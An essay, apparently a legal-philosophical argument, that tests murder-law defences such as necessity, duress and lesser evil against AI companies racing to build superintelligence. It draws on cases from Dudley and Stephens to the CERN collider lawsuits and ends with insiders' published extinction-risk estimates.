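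Curran uses a case about AI to show what follows from refusing to add up different people's complaints when deciding whom to help. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for ten patients to have operations that will almost certainly save them. Or he can fund AI security research in a country of a hundred million people, who face a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe, and halve that chance. On average the research saves fifty people and the operations save ten, but the research improves each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million. Curran argues that people who are sceptical about adding up complaints should not favour options like the research, whether they judge ex ante or ex post.

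This argument is about giving to charity, and it does little to excuse a company that creates the danger. A complaint about a one-in-two-million chance of death is easy to dismiss beside a dying patient's. But few people have ever agreed to run a risk anywhere near one in twenty for someone else's convenience, so each person's complaint about a risk that size is serious on its own, without adding up all eight billion.

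### Programming a car before anyone is in the road

German lawyers have debated a practical version of this argument, over whether a programmer may set a driverless car to hit as few people as possible. German courts refuse to weigh one life against several, so a driver who swerves into one pedestrian to avoid hitting five has no justification. But the programmer makes the choice years in advance, before anyone can know who the one pedestrian and the five will be.

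An ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio reported in 2017. It ruled out any choice between victims by age, sex or health, and repeated that nobody may set one victim off against another. Yet it thought a general program to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. If the program makes every road user safer to the same degree, it is in the interest even of those a car will later hit, because nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The members admitted that they had not agreed on every aspect of the question.

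This argument is close to Frick's reasoning about Ann, and it has the same weakness as the opaque boxes argument. When the car swerves, it endangers a real person who would otherwise have been safe, and it is not obvious why it should matter to her that the programmer did not know who she would be. The Constitutional Court's decision on hijacked airliners is also a problem for the commission. Parliament could have defended the law allowing them to be shot down in the same way, since shooting one down would save some people on the ground, and any of us might be among them.

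Even the commission's more permissive view would not help the AI company much. That view depends on the program lowering the danger to everyone, as Vaccine 2 did for the children. A company that adds a one-in-twenty risk to people who were otherwise safe raises the danger to them. The commission also said that those who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. That principle seems to count against AI builders if some people build AI and profit from it while others have never used it.

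### Whether it is worse if nobody is left

The two gases are equally bad whether measured by average deaths or by each person's chance of dying. A well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps to explain why the two methods give the same result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began, roughly, with the principle that we should choose one option over another if it is better for each person, taking uncertainty into account. He combined this with impartiality and the standard theory of rational choice under risk to derive a form of utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare.

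His theorem applies only to a fixed population and cannot compare futures in which different numbers of people exist, a limit that matters a great deal for extinction. If the independent gas kills 80 million people, the 7.92 billion survivors can have children, but the correlated gas has a 1 per cent chance of ending the human race.

In his classic argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing.

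Curran reports an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that, on very conservative assumptions, at least 100 trillion people are still to come on average. If so, a 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean a trillion fewer future lives on average, 12,500 times the 80 million deaths expected from either gas. Anyone who accepts that calculation will think the correlated gas much worse than the independent one, although a jury could more easily call the independent one murder.

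The obvious contractualist reply is that if the gas kills everyone, those future people will never exist, and someone who never exists has no complaint. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with *longtermism*, the view that we should give most of our attention to the very far future. But Curran's other article assumes for the sake of argument that future people do have claims on us. Its objection is that our efforts change any one person's prospects very little, whereas a company with a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity changes them a lot.

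I don't think the case for treating extinction as worse has to depend on trillions of people who may never live. If 80 million people die, survivors can bury them, look after their children, punish whoever was responsible and stop the next company from doing it again, but extinction leaves no one to do any of this. People now alive also care about what comes after them, and would lose the grandchildren, languages and unfinished work they expected to leave behind. Extinction also leaves no one bereaved, which does take away some suffering, but very few people would choose the correlated gas for that reason.

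A homicide charge could not include any of these additional losses. Under English law, only someone who has been born can be a murder victim, so a court could count eight billion victims at most. To recognise what is different about extinction, a legislature would have to create an endangerment offence for it.

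## Does it matter if the victims were in danger anyway?

The head of the AI company might say that the people he endangers were never safe in the first place. He could mean any of three things:

- They would soon have died of something else.
- Someone else would have killed them.
- His work might kill them, but on the whole it makes them safer.

People easily run these claims together, but they differ a great deal in strength.

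### The victim was dying

The jury in *Dudley and Stephens* found that Richard Parker would probably have died before the men who killed him, but this did not help them. Parker still had some chance of survival, and the High Court noted that a ship might have come the next day.

Certainty that the victims would die anyway would not have helped much either, because every killing only brings forward an inevitable death. A man who shoots a ninety-year-old woman takes fewer years from her than he would from her granddaughter, but either killing would be murder. If the law excused killing people who had little time left, it would give the least protection to hospital patients.

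Even so, an English court once allowed doctors to kill someone who was going to die soon. The Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), decided in September 2000, concerned twin girls joined at the lower abdomen, called Jodie and Mary in the judgments. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and she survived only because Jodie's heart pumped blood for both through a shared artery. The strain would kill Jodie, and therefore both girls, within about three to six months, or perhaps a little longer. If surgeons separated them, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, would not agree to kill one daughter even to save the other, so the hospital asked the courts for permission.

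The first judge allowed the operation, reasoning that it merely withdrew Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may stop treating a patient. The appeal judges held that it would kill her, because the surgeons would cut into her body and clamp the artery that kept her alive. Lord Justice Brooke added that under *Woollin* the surgeons would intend Mary's death, because they knew it was virtually certain. Her short life expectancy did not put her outside the law of homicide. A lawyer assisting the court argued that this law would apply to an intruder who broke into the hospital and stabbed Mary, and Brooke agreed.

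The operation would therefore be murder unless necessity could justify it. Brooke thought it met all three of Stephen's conditions, including proportion, because family law required the court to put Jodie's interests before Mary's. He still had to explain why Stephen's principle could cover an operation that would kill Mary, since Stephen had written in 1887 that it did not cover shipwrecked sailors who kill a boy to eat him.

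He did this by answering the questions Lord Coleridge had asked in 1884. Coleridge had asked how anyone could compare the value of lives. Brooke replied that nobody had to pick a victim here, because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death" and no treatment could change that. Coleridge had also asked who would judge the necessity, and Brooke pointed out that doctors would almost always have time to put such a case to a court before operating.

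Lord Justice Ward reached the same result for different reasons. He reasoned that the doctors had conflicting duties to the two girls, and that Mary, through no fault of her own, was killing Jodie by living off her blood. He compared the surgeons to someone who shoots a six-year-old boy to stop him firing a gun at everyone in a playground. The boy is too young to commit a crime, but other people may still defend his victims.

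Ward worried that people would wrongly take the decision to mean that a doctor could kill a patient who was bound to die. It applied only if one person could not be saved without causing a second person's death, the second's continued existence would inevitably kill the first within a short time, and the second could never live independently. Mary's case was distinctive because keeping her alive would kill her sister. Parker's case fails the test, since he was not killing anyone and could have lived if a ship had come.

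The rule on painkillers supports this reading. A doctor may give a dying cancer patient enough painkiller to control her pain, knowing that it will shorten her life, but may not give her a lethal injection to end her suffering. She is equally close to death in both cases. The painkiller is lawful because it is proper treatment for her, not because she has little time left.

Brooke did go further in one example, that of an aircraft out of control, running out of fuel and heading for a crowded town. He thought similar reasoning would apply to bringing it down on waste ground, because the people on board were going to die anyway.

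Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar argument in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). A new law allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if hijackers meant to use it as a weapon and nothing else could stop them. Supporters of the law argued that the passengers were doomed. The court replied that the constitution protects everyone's life and dignity equally, however long they have left. It also said that the people giving the order could not usually be sure the passengers were doomed.

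The evidence for this second point was strong. A pilots' association told the court that fighter pilots cannot get close enough to see much, and that a hijacker's aims can usually only be guessed at until the end. Cabin crew added that news must pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, and the situation may change within seconds. In January 2003 an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a small plane, threatening to crash it into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after he got the telephone call he wanted.

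The argument from uncertainty seems more convincing than the argument from equality. Equal protection explains why a minister may not treat the passengers as already dead, but not why taking ten minutes of someone's life should be as bad as taking forty years. Still, the two arguments work well together, because officials who think doomed people count for less will be too quick to decide that people are doomed.

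The court left open whether someone who shot down an airliner despite the ruling would be guilty of a crime. It also left open whether people might have a duty to give up their lives if an attack threatened to destroy society itself.

Mary had months to live and hijacked passengers may have only minutes, but people alive today have about forty years left on average. If forty years were short enough to excuse killing them, no court could convict anyone of murder.

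### Someone else would have done it

Suppose a contract killer learns that his client has a second gunman waiting in case he refuses. He takes the job and shoots the victim, who would have died that afternoon anyway. He is still guilty of murder, because he caused the death that actually happened. If the second gunman's presence gave him a defence, any two killers could escape conviction by acting as each other's backup.

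In the airliner case, too, someone else would have killed the passengers, since the hijackers would have crashed the plane if the air force had held its fire. The Federal Constitutional Court still ruled that the state could not kill the passengers.

Some moral traditions are more lenient. Brooke described advice that rabbis reportedly gave in 1977 to the parents of another pair of conjoined twins. In one of their examples, bandits surround a caravan and demand a particular traveller to execute, in return for letting everyone else go. The rabbis thought that the others could hand him over because he was already "designated for death".

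The travellers kill to save all their other companions, the soldier in Judge Cassese's firing squad kills to save his own life, and the contract killer kills for a fee. In each case, the substitute killer makes refusing less useful but does not supply a reason to kill. The travellers and the soldier have a serious reason of their own, which the contract killer lacks. An AI company that says its rivals will build the system anyway therefore still has to say what good it does by being the one to build it.

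The comparison with a substitute killer can also be misleading when the danger is only a risk, because risks from two companies can accumulate even though a victim can be killed only once. If each company releases a system with an independent 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 9.75 per cent. One company's risk replaces the other's only if the first to finish prevents the second from going ahead.

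### When the act lowers the danger

*In re A* quotes an example from Lord Goff, a Law Lord. A man who drags a stranger out of the path of an oncoming vehicle does nothing wrong, although dragging a stranger would normally be an assault. He might break the stranger's neck, but the stranger is much safer being dragged clear than left in the road.

An AI developer might make a similar claim. Suppose it believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its rivals will kill everyone, and that it can cut this to 8 per cent by joining them. If it is right, joining saves 160 million lives on average and raises everyone's chance of survival from 90 to 92 per cent. Nobody loses their life to save somebody else, as the airliner's passengers would have done. This argument is much better than saying that the victims were already dying or that someone else would have killed them.

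Suppose that the first system finished determines the outcome, and that the developer has an even chance of finishing first. The total risk is then the average of the developer's risk and its rivals'. For the total to fall to 8 per cent, the developer's system must have no more than a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone, while its rivals' risk stays at 10 per cent. The following table uses invented figures to show how easily the benefit disappears.

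| What the developer does | Risk if it finishes first | Risk if a rival finishes first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 10% | 10% |
| Joins, is safer, and nobody hurries | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Joins but is no safer than its rivals | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Joins, is safer, and everyone hurries slightly | 7% | 11% | 9% |
| Joins, is safer, and everyone hurries a lot | 9% | 13% | 11% |

If the extra competition adds more than two percentage points to both risks, the developer has made everybody less safe, even though its own system is still the safest.

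The 8 per cent figure also combines two different possibilities. If the dangers of the systems are unrelated, the developer has a 4.7 per cent chance of saving everyone from a rival's system that would have killed them, and a 2.7 per cent chance of killing everyone when the rival's system would have been harmless. The two-point improvement is the difference between these chances. The developer can't dismiss the people it might kill as doomed, since they had a 90 per cent chance of living without it. It has to show that it is more likely to save them than to kill them.

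The developer also has options other than staying out, and might do more good by helping its most careful rival or pressing for a law that slows all developers down. If either would bring the risk down to 5 per cent, joining the race is not the lesser evil when the risk would then be 8 per cent.

Another problem arises if every company reasons this way. Suppose one company working alone would take its time and run a 6 per cent risk, and each new competitor makes them all hurry and adds one percentage point. Five equally careful companies each believe they are the safest and join to reduce the danger. None is safer than the others, and their competition raises the total risk to 10 per cent.

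Each company then partly causes the 10 per cent risk that it treats as a fixed danger from its rivals. Any one of them might truthfully say that the others would not slow down if it stopped. But if four stopped and the last one worked more slowly, the risk would fall back to 6 per cent, and if all five stopped, there would be none. If this reasoning justifies one company, it justifies all five, and the result is more dangerous than if none of them had used it.

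A particular developer could lower the danger, but whether it does is a question of fact. It is most likely to do so if it joins late, when the others are already going as fast as they can, and has a clear lead in safety. It is least likely to do so if it was among the first to start, because it can hardly justify starting by pointing to a race it helped create.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

One can argue that building the technology makes people safer without mentioning rivals. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you. He thinks this fits better than the comparison some writers have made to playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually. Responding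 to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises average life expectancy when:

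(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 per cent. But on this measure, about two extra years of life would be enough to outweigh a 5 per cent risk.

The comparison matters legally as well as morally, because the law treats a man who plays Russian roulette as reckless, but not a surgeon who has a good reason to operate.

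Bostrom's other models calculate how long to wait before launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In one table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, each future year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the year before. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch immediately. The best wait is 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and about eleven years if it starts at 50 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, even a starting risk of 5 per cent justifies waiting seven or eight months.

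These results support building superintelligence more than racing to build it. Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful when a system is ready but not yet in full use, because researchers can then test that system directly. He often finds that a pause of months or a few years would be best, but he also notes that the leading companies are only months apart, which leaves each little room to pause alone. A company that skips the pause because of its rivals is taking a larger risk than he calculates would be best.

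The comparison with surgery has other weaknesses. Bostrom's heart patient has months to live, but a healthy child may have eighty years, during which doctors might find treatments for ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could make a much longer delay worthwhile. Surgeons also know from past operations how often patients die, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, and a failed launch could kill everyone rather than one patient.

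Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Some readers objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet humanity's survival on a very slim chance of immortality. If any of them had taken the bet and lost, none of us would exist. This is a good objection to deciding what to do from his figures alone, but it does not show that the lives of people now dying count for nothing.

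### Has the patient agreed?

In English law, an adult who is able to decide for herself may refuse an operation even if it would save her life, and a surgeon who operated anyway, however good the odds, would be assaulting her. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

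Haggstrom also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom himself observes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and some of his models allow for that caution. Someone could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but Haggstrom regards that as paternalism.

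In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds could help. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not justify a company going ahead without asking anyone.

The company could not presume that people agree, as a surgeon may with an unconscious stranger who urgently needs an operation. The surgeon can't ask him, and most people would want her to save them. The people an AI company endangers are mostly conscious, and some are already objecting. Using the company's products would not count as agreement. The Federal Constitutional Court heard a similar argument, that people who board a plane accept that the air force may shoot it down if hijackers take it over, and called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".

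Requiring everyone's agreement is unrealistic, as Haggstrom acknowledges, because a single refusal would then block the technology for good. It would also let a healthy twenty-year-old deny a dying eighty-year-old her only hope. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, but the technology cannot be launched for them alone.

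A majority vote differs from a patient's consent, since the other patients on a ward can't vote to operate on someone who refuses. But governments impose some risks on people who voted against them, for example when they build roads or power stations. We accept this partly because those people had a say, and because the government must answer to them afterwards. Extinction may leave no one to answer to, so approval has to come before the risk is taken.

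In the case of the twins, the Court of Appeal approved the operation in advance and overruled the parents, but only after hearing separate lawyers for the parents, the hospital, Jodie and Mary. Surgeons separated the girls that November; Mary died and Jodie survived. The twins were babies and could not speak for themselves, so there was more reason to decide for them than for billions of adults. A developer that really can cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8 has a strong case, but it should have to make that case to someone who can refuse permission.

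## How have small chances of killing everyone been judged before?

At least three times since 1940, scientists or judges have considered an act that some people feared could destroy humanity. Physicists worried that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the air. Critics of two particle colliders, machines that smash particles together, thought the collisions might destroy the Earth. In 1996, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, considered whether a country may ever use nuclear weapons.

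| | Chance of killing everyone | Reason for taking it | Who decided | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test, 1945 | Reportedly below three in a million | Fear of a German bomb | The people building it | One man's private limit |
| Colliders, 1999–2010 | Probably zero; upper limits as high as one in 10,000 | Scientific knowledge | Laboratories and governments | In Germany, that science must practically rule out disaster |
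| Nuclear weapons, 1996 | No figure given | A state's survival | In the extreme case, nobody | Self-defence and the laws of war |

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, visited Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the American project. As Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's account, they drove to a lake to talk in secret. Oppenheimer explained that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse light atoms, releasing more energy. If the hydrogen in the sea or the nitrogen in the air started to fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet.

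A fire spreads only if each burning part heats the next enough to light it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, who wrote up the Manhattan Project's calculations in 1946, found that burning air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. At the most dangerous temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their argument convincing, but notes that they still mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and that they recommended further work.

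Compton gave a less reassuring account when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959. Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that he said the calculated chance was slightly less. Compton also told her, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending humanity. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes the same interview but gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

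There are good reasons to doubt both numbers. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no probability, and Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck's article.

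If Compton meant what he said, he thought extinction was much worse than the number of deaths alone would suggest. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 deaths on average. Suppose that a German victory would have killed ten million people and that the bomb was certain to prevent it. Someone who only counted deaths would have accepted a risk of up to one in 230, more than a thousand times Compton's limit. But his two statements are hard to reconcile, because preferring Nazi rule to *any* chance of extinction is an absolute prohibition, and he was willing to take a chance of just under three in a million.

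The project was under pressure because of fears that Germany would build a bomb first. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Germany had mostly given up by 1942. It surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Americans tested their bomb, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative by the time of the test. Inside Science reports that the physicists knew by then that the air could not catch fire. They went ahead because they thought they had ruled out the danger, so the test is a poor precedent for accepting a danger that one believes is real.

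### How many deaths is a small risk?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei at very high energies. Critics feared that this might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Most physicists thought physical theory ruled this out, but two groups also looked for evidence in nature. For example, cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The groups used such evidence to calculate upper limits on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years of operation.

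One group's main limit on the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth was one in 50 million per ten-year run, and it concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this is wrong, because that period contains 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk were as high as the limit allowed, the collider would probably destroy the Earth in that time. The other group at first published limits as high as one in 10,000 and said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, it withdrew the remark and recalculated its highest limit as one in 100,000.

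Kent multiplies these limits by the world's population, then about six billion. A risk of one in 50 million means 120 deaths on average, and one in 100,000 means 60,000. He argues that a cautious society should regard a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain deaths of that average number of people. Nobody would have let Brookhaven run an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, so a limit of one in 50 million was not reassuring by itself. The leader of the group that had calculated that limit called the multiplication "absurd".

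Kent accepts that the true risk was zero if current physics is right, but he disputes that the upper limits on it were good enough by themselves. Britain's rules on nuclear waste were far stricter, aiming to keep the yearly chance of serious harm below one in a million even for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent calculates that applying the same standard to the whole world's population would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be well below one in a thousand million million. If future generations count too, it would have to be ten million times smaller again.

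These limits may be impossibly strict, and Kent concedes that the benefits of research could justify a higher limit. But the colliders' defenders had said that the risk was negligible, not that the benefits outweighed it.

Some policymakers at the laboratories considered an "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years anyway, but we would not forgive an industry for killing an extra 10,000 people a year just because far more die naturally.

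A one-in-twenty risk would fail even the weakest of these tests. It is 500 times the one-in-10,000 risk that, according to Kent, no sane person would cite to reassure the public.

### Why the lawsuits failed

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, then built a much more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider. This time, opponents mainly feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth, and several of them went to court. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that a Swiss court dismissed one claim because a treaty protects CERN from being sued there, and that the European Court of Human Rights refused another request in a short email that gave no reasons.

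Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued, arguing that the US government had to study the collider's environmental effects before it started, as American law requires for any "major Federal action". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled that she had no jurisdiction. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the building cost, and had no vote on CERN's council, so the collider was not a major federal action. Gillmor thought the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but said that such policy disagreements belonged in politics.

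Wagner appealed and lost for a different reason. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) held that he lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. He had to show a credible threat of harm, and "speculative fear" was not enough. He also had to show that the American government was responsible and that a ruling would help him. The government did not control CERN, and nobody had properly served CERN with the claim, so an order against the government would not have stopped the collider.

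A German woman living in Zurich got closer to a ruling on the danger itself. She wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy, and said that in the worst case the Earth might have less than five years left. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint but explained what the constitution requires (BVerfG 2010). The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must protect people. If a scientific project could cause an apocalyptic disaster, the current state of science must *practically exclude* that result. If experts seriously discuss such a disaster, or cannot completely rule it out, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the project itself.

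This is a strict test, but the woman still had to give a coherent account of how the disaster could happen. The court held that this was required however large the feared harm, because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a catastrophe. Parts of her theory had never been published or even worked out in outline. The judges also thought that weighing scientific opinions was the government's job, and that a court could check whether the government had done it responsibly but could not settle a scientific dispute. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a court in North Rhine-Westphalia later found that danger from the collider was impossible given the state of scientific knowledge.

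The BVerfG distinguished the woman's case from its earlier decisions on nuclear power. In those, everyone accepted that radioactivity could kill, and the dispute was only about whether engineers could control it. A company whose head puts the risk of extinction at one in twenty looks more like the nuclear industry than CERN. Critics would still have to explain how the disaster might happen, but the company could hardly claim that they had invented the danger.

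### How a judge might decide

Johnson, writing before the 2010 decisions, thinks courts should be willing to rule on such claims. He explains why the usual legal methods would give a judge little help.

An American judge can order a temporary halt if the case raises "serious questions" and stopping would do far less harm than carrying on. The destruction of the Earth easily outweighs a delay to research, so the decision depends on whether the fear is serious. The judge can't check the physics, and the expert witnesses all have something at stake. Johnson writes that they generally fear for either their livelihoods or their lives. The usual advice to prefer testable theories doesn't help either when the only decisive test might destroy the Earth.

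Cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much either. If the loss of the Earth is infinitely bad, any risk of it above zero, even one in a trillion, is infinitely bad too. CERN's physicists had said that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean zero risk or a tiny one. Richard Posner, an American judge and economist, avoided infinity by putting the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He estimated that the Brookhaven collider would do $100 million more harm than good. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with equally plausible ones and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

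Johnson proposes that judges examine the scientists instead of the science, asking how new the theory is, how likely the researchers are to have made mistakes, whether the group discourages dissent, and who gains from a finding of safety. CERN does not do well on these questions. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make black holes. New theories in 2001 suggested that CERN's collider could make them, so by 2003 the safety argument was that the black holes would evaporate. After a physicist questioned whether they would, CERN adopted a third argument in 2008, based on the survival of certain stars. Everyone who wrote the two main papers behind it had ties to CERN. Johnson thinks it would be a scandal if a drug company approved its own product this way.

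He also describes the choice facing a physicist with private doubts. If she speaks out and the experiment goes ahead safely, she will be ridiculed. If she speaks out and stops the experiment, she can never prove that she was right. If she keeps quiet and the Earth is destroyed, no one will survive to blame her. Her career interests therefore favour supporting the project, whatever she thinks of the danger.

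American courts do sometimes forbid an act only because it is dangerous. In a 1946 case that Johnson discusses, a coal company planned to remove the pillars holding up its mine, and a railway company feared this would cause a landslide onto its trains. The trial judge thought a landslide was very unlikely to hit a train, but the appeal court ruled for the railway, saying, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that would also forbid running trains, because they put lives at risk too. The rule is much more sensible if it applies only to risks that one business imposes on people who get nothing from it.

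Johnson thought the chance of a black hole disaster was very slight, and he took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. His questions can reveal good reasons not to take a safety claim on trust without showing that the claim is false, so a judge who relied on them alone might halt a harmless experiment because its scientists were arrogant.

### When a state's survival is at stake

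Nobody in the collider cases claimed to be acting under threat. The International Court of Justice dealt with a much more serious kind of pressure in its advisory opinion of July 1996, after the United Nations General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits a country to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they are very influential.

The judges accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation. Some governments argued that any use would probably lead to a wider nuclear war, and so could never be proportionate self-defence. The Court declined to estimate that risk and said only that states considering a nuclear response should bear such dangers in mind.

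The judges held that using nuclear weapons would *generally* break the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish them from soldiers. But they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". They split seven to seven, and the President, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie in favour of this ruling. In a separate declaration he warned against placing the survival of a state above that of humanity.

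The seven judges who voted against this paragraph had conflicting reasons. Judges Weeramantry, Koroma and Shahabuddeen thought the Court should have declared every use unlawful. Koroma argued that the weapons' effects make every use unlawful, whatever the circumstances. Shahabuddeen reasoned that the law gives states freedom of action on the assumption that other states and their peoples will continue to exist, so this freedom can't include a right to wipe them out.

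Judge Schwebel, an American, objected from the other side, calling it "astounding" that the Court had no answer to the most important question about the use of force in our time. He thought some uses of nuclear weapons could be lawful, such as destroying a hostile submarine far out at sea. Judge Higgins, from Britain, also thought the Court had a duty to answer. Judge Oda would have refused the request altogether.

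Judge Guillaume, from France, made the closest comparison to duress. He thought that international law could not stop a state from using nuclear weapons if they were its last means of survival, and compared this to an excuse found in every system of criminal law. But English law bars that excuse for murder. If the comparison with individuals is sound, it supports Koroma's view at least as well as Guillaume's, since a nuclear war would kill people in countries that had threatened nobody.

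### Who may judge the risk?

Nobody in these episodes applied the bar on duress and necessity. Nobody had died, no prosecutor had charged anyone with murder, and the scientists did not intend to kill. A state that fires a nuclear weapon usually intends to kill, but the Court was considering the law between states, not the guilt of the person who gives the order.

Lord Coleridge's question of who is to judge the necessity came up each time, however, and whoever judged it usually wanted to go ahead. Compton helped to run the bomb project whose risk he was judging. CERN relied on its own physicists, and the German judges left the decision to a government that helped to pay for the collider. The International Court of Justice left the extreme case open, which in practice leaves the decision to a state that believes it is about to be destroyed and is therefore poorly placed to judge calmly.

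Judges have a reasonable excuse for leaving such decisions to governments, which can consult more experts and must answer to voters. But a government answers only to its own voters, and people in every other country would die too. Leaving decisions about the colliders to governments did little harm, because almost all the experts thought the colliders were safe. Leaving the decision to governments is harder to defend when the people creating the danger themselves say it is large.

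Kent proposes that society should agree on an acceptable limit before anyone plans a dangerous experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate. Compton said he had a limit and would have accepted defeat rather than exceed it. But he chose it himself, and the public learned of it fourteen years after the test.

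## How would these defences fare for an AI developer who pleads the race?

Compton did not reveal his limit to the public until 1959. People at the leading AI companies give their estimates in public while the work goes on, and their figures are more than ten thousand times higher than his.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), said publicly that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He was talking about future systems; ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher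 puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models "low".

Other figures, which do not all measure the same thing, appear in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), and If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares' book.

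| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | About 20% | "Doom", which need not mean extinction |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
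| Typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey | 5% | Extinction or something similarly severe |

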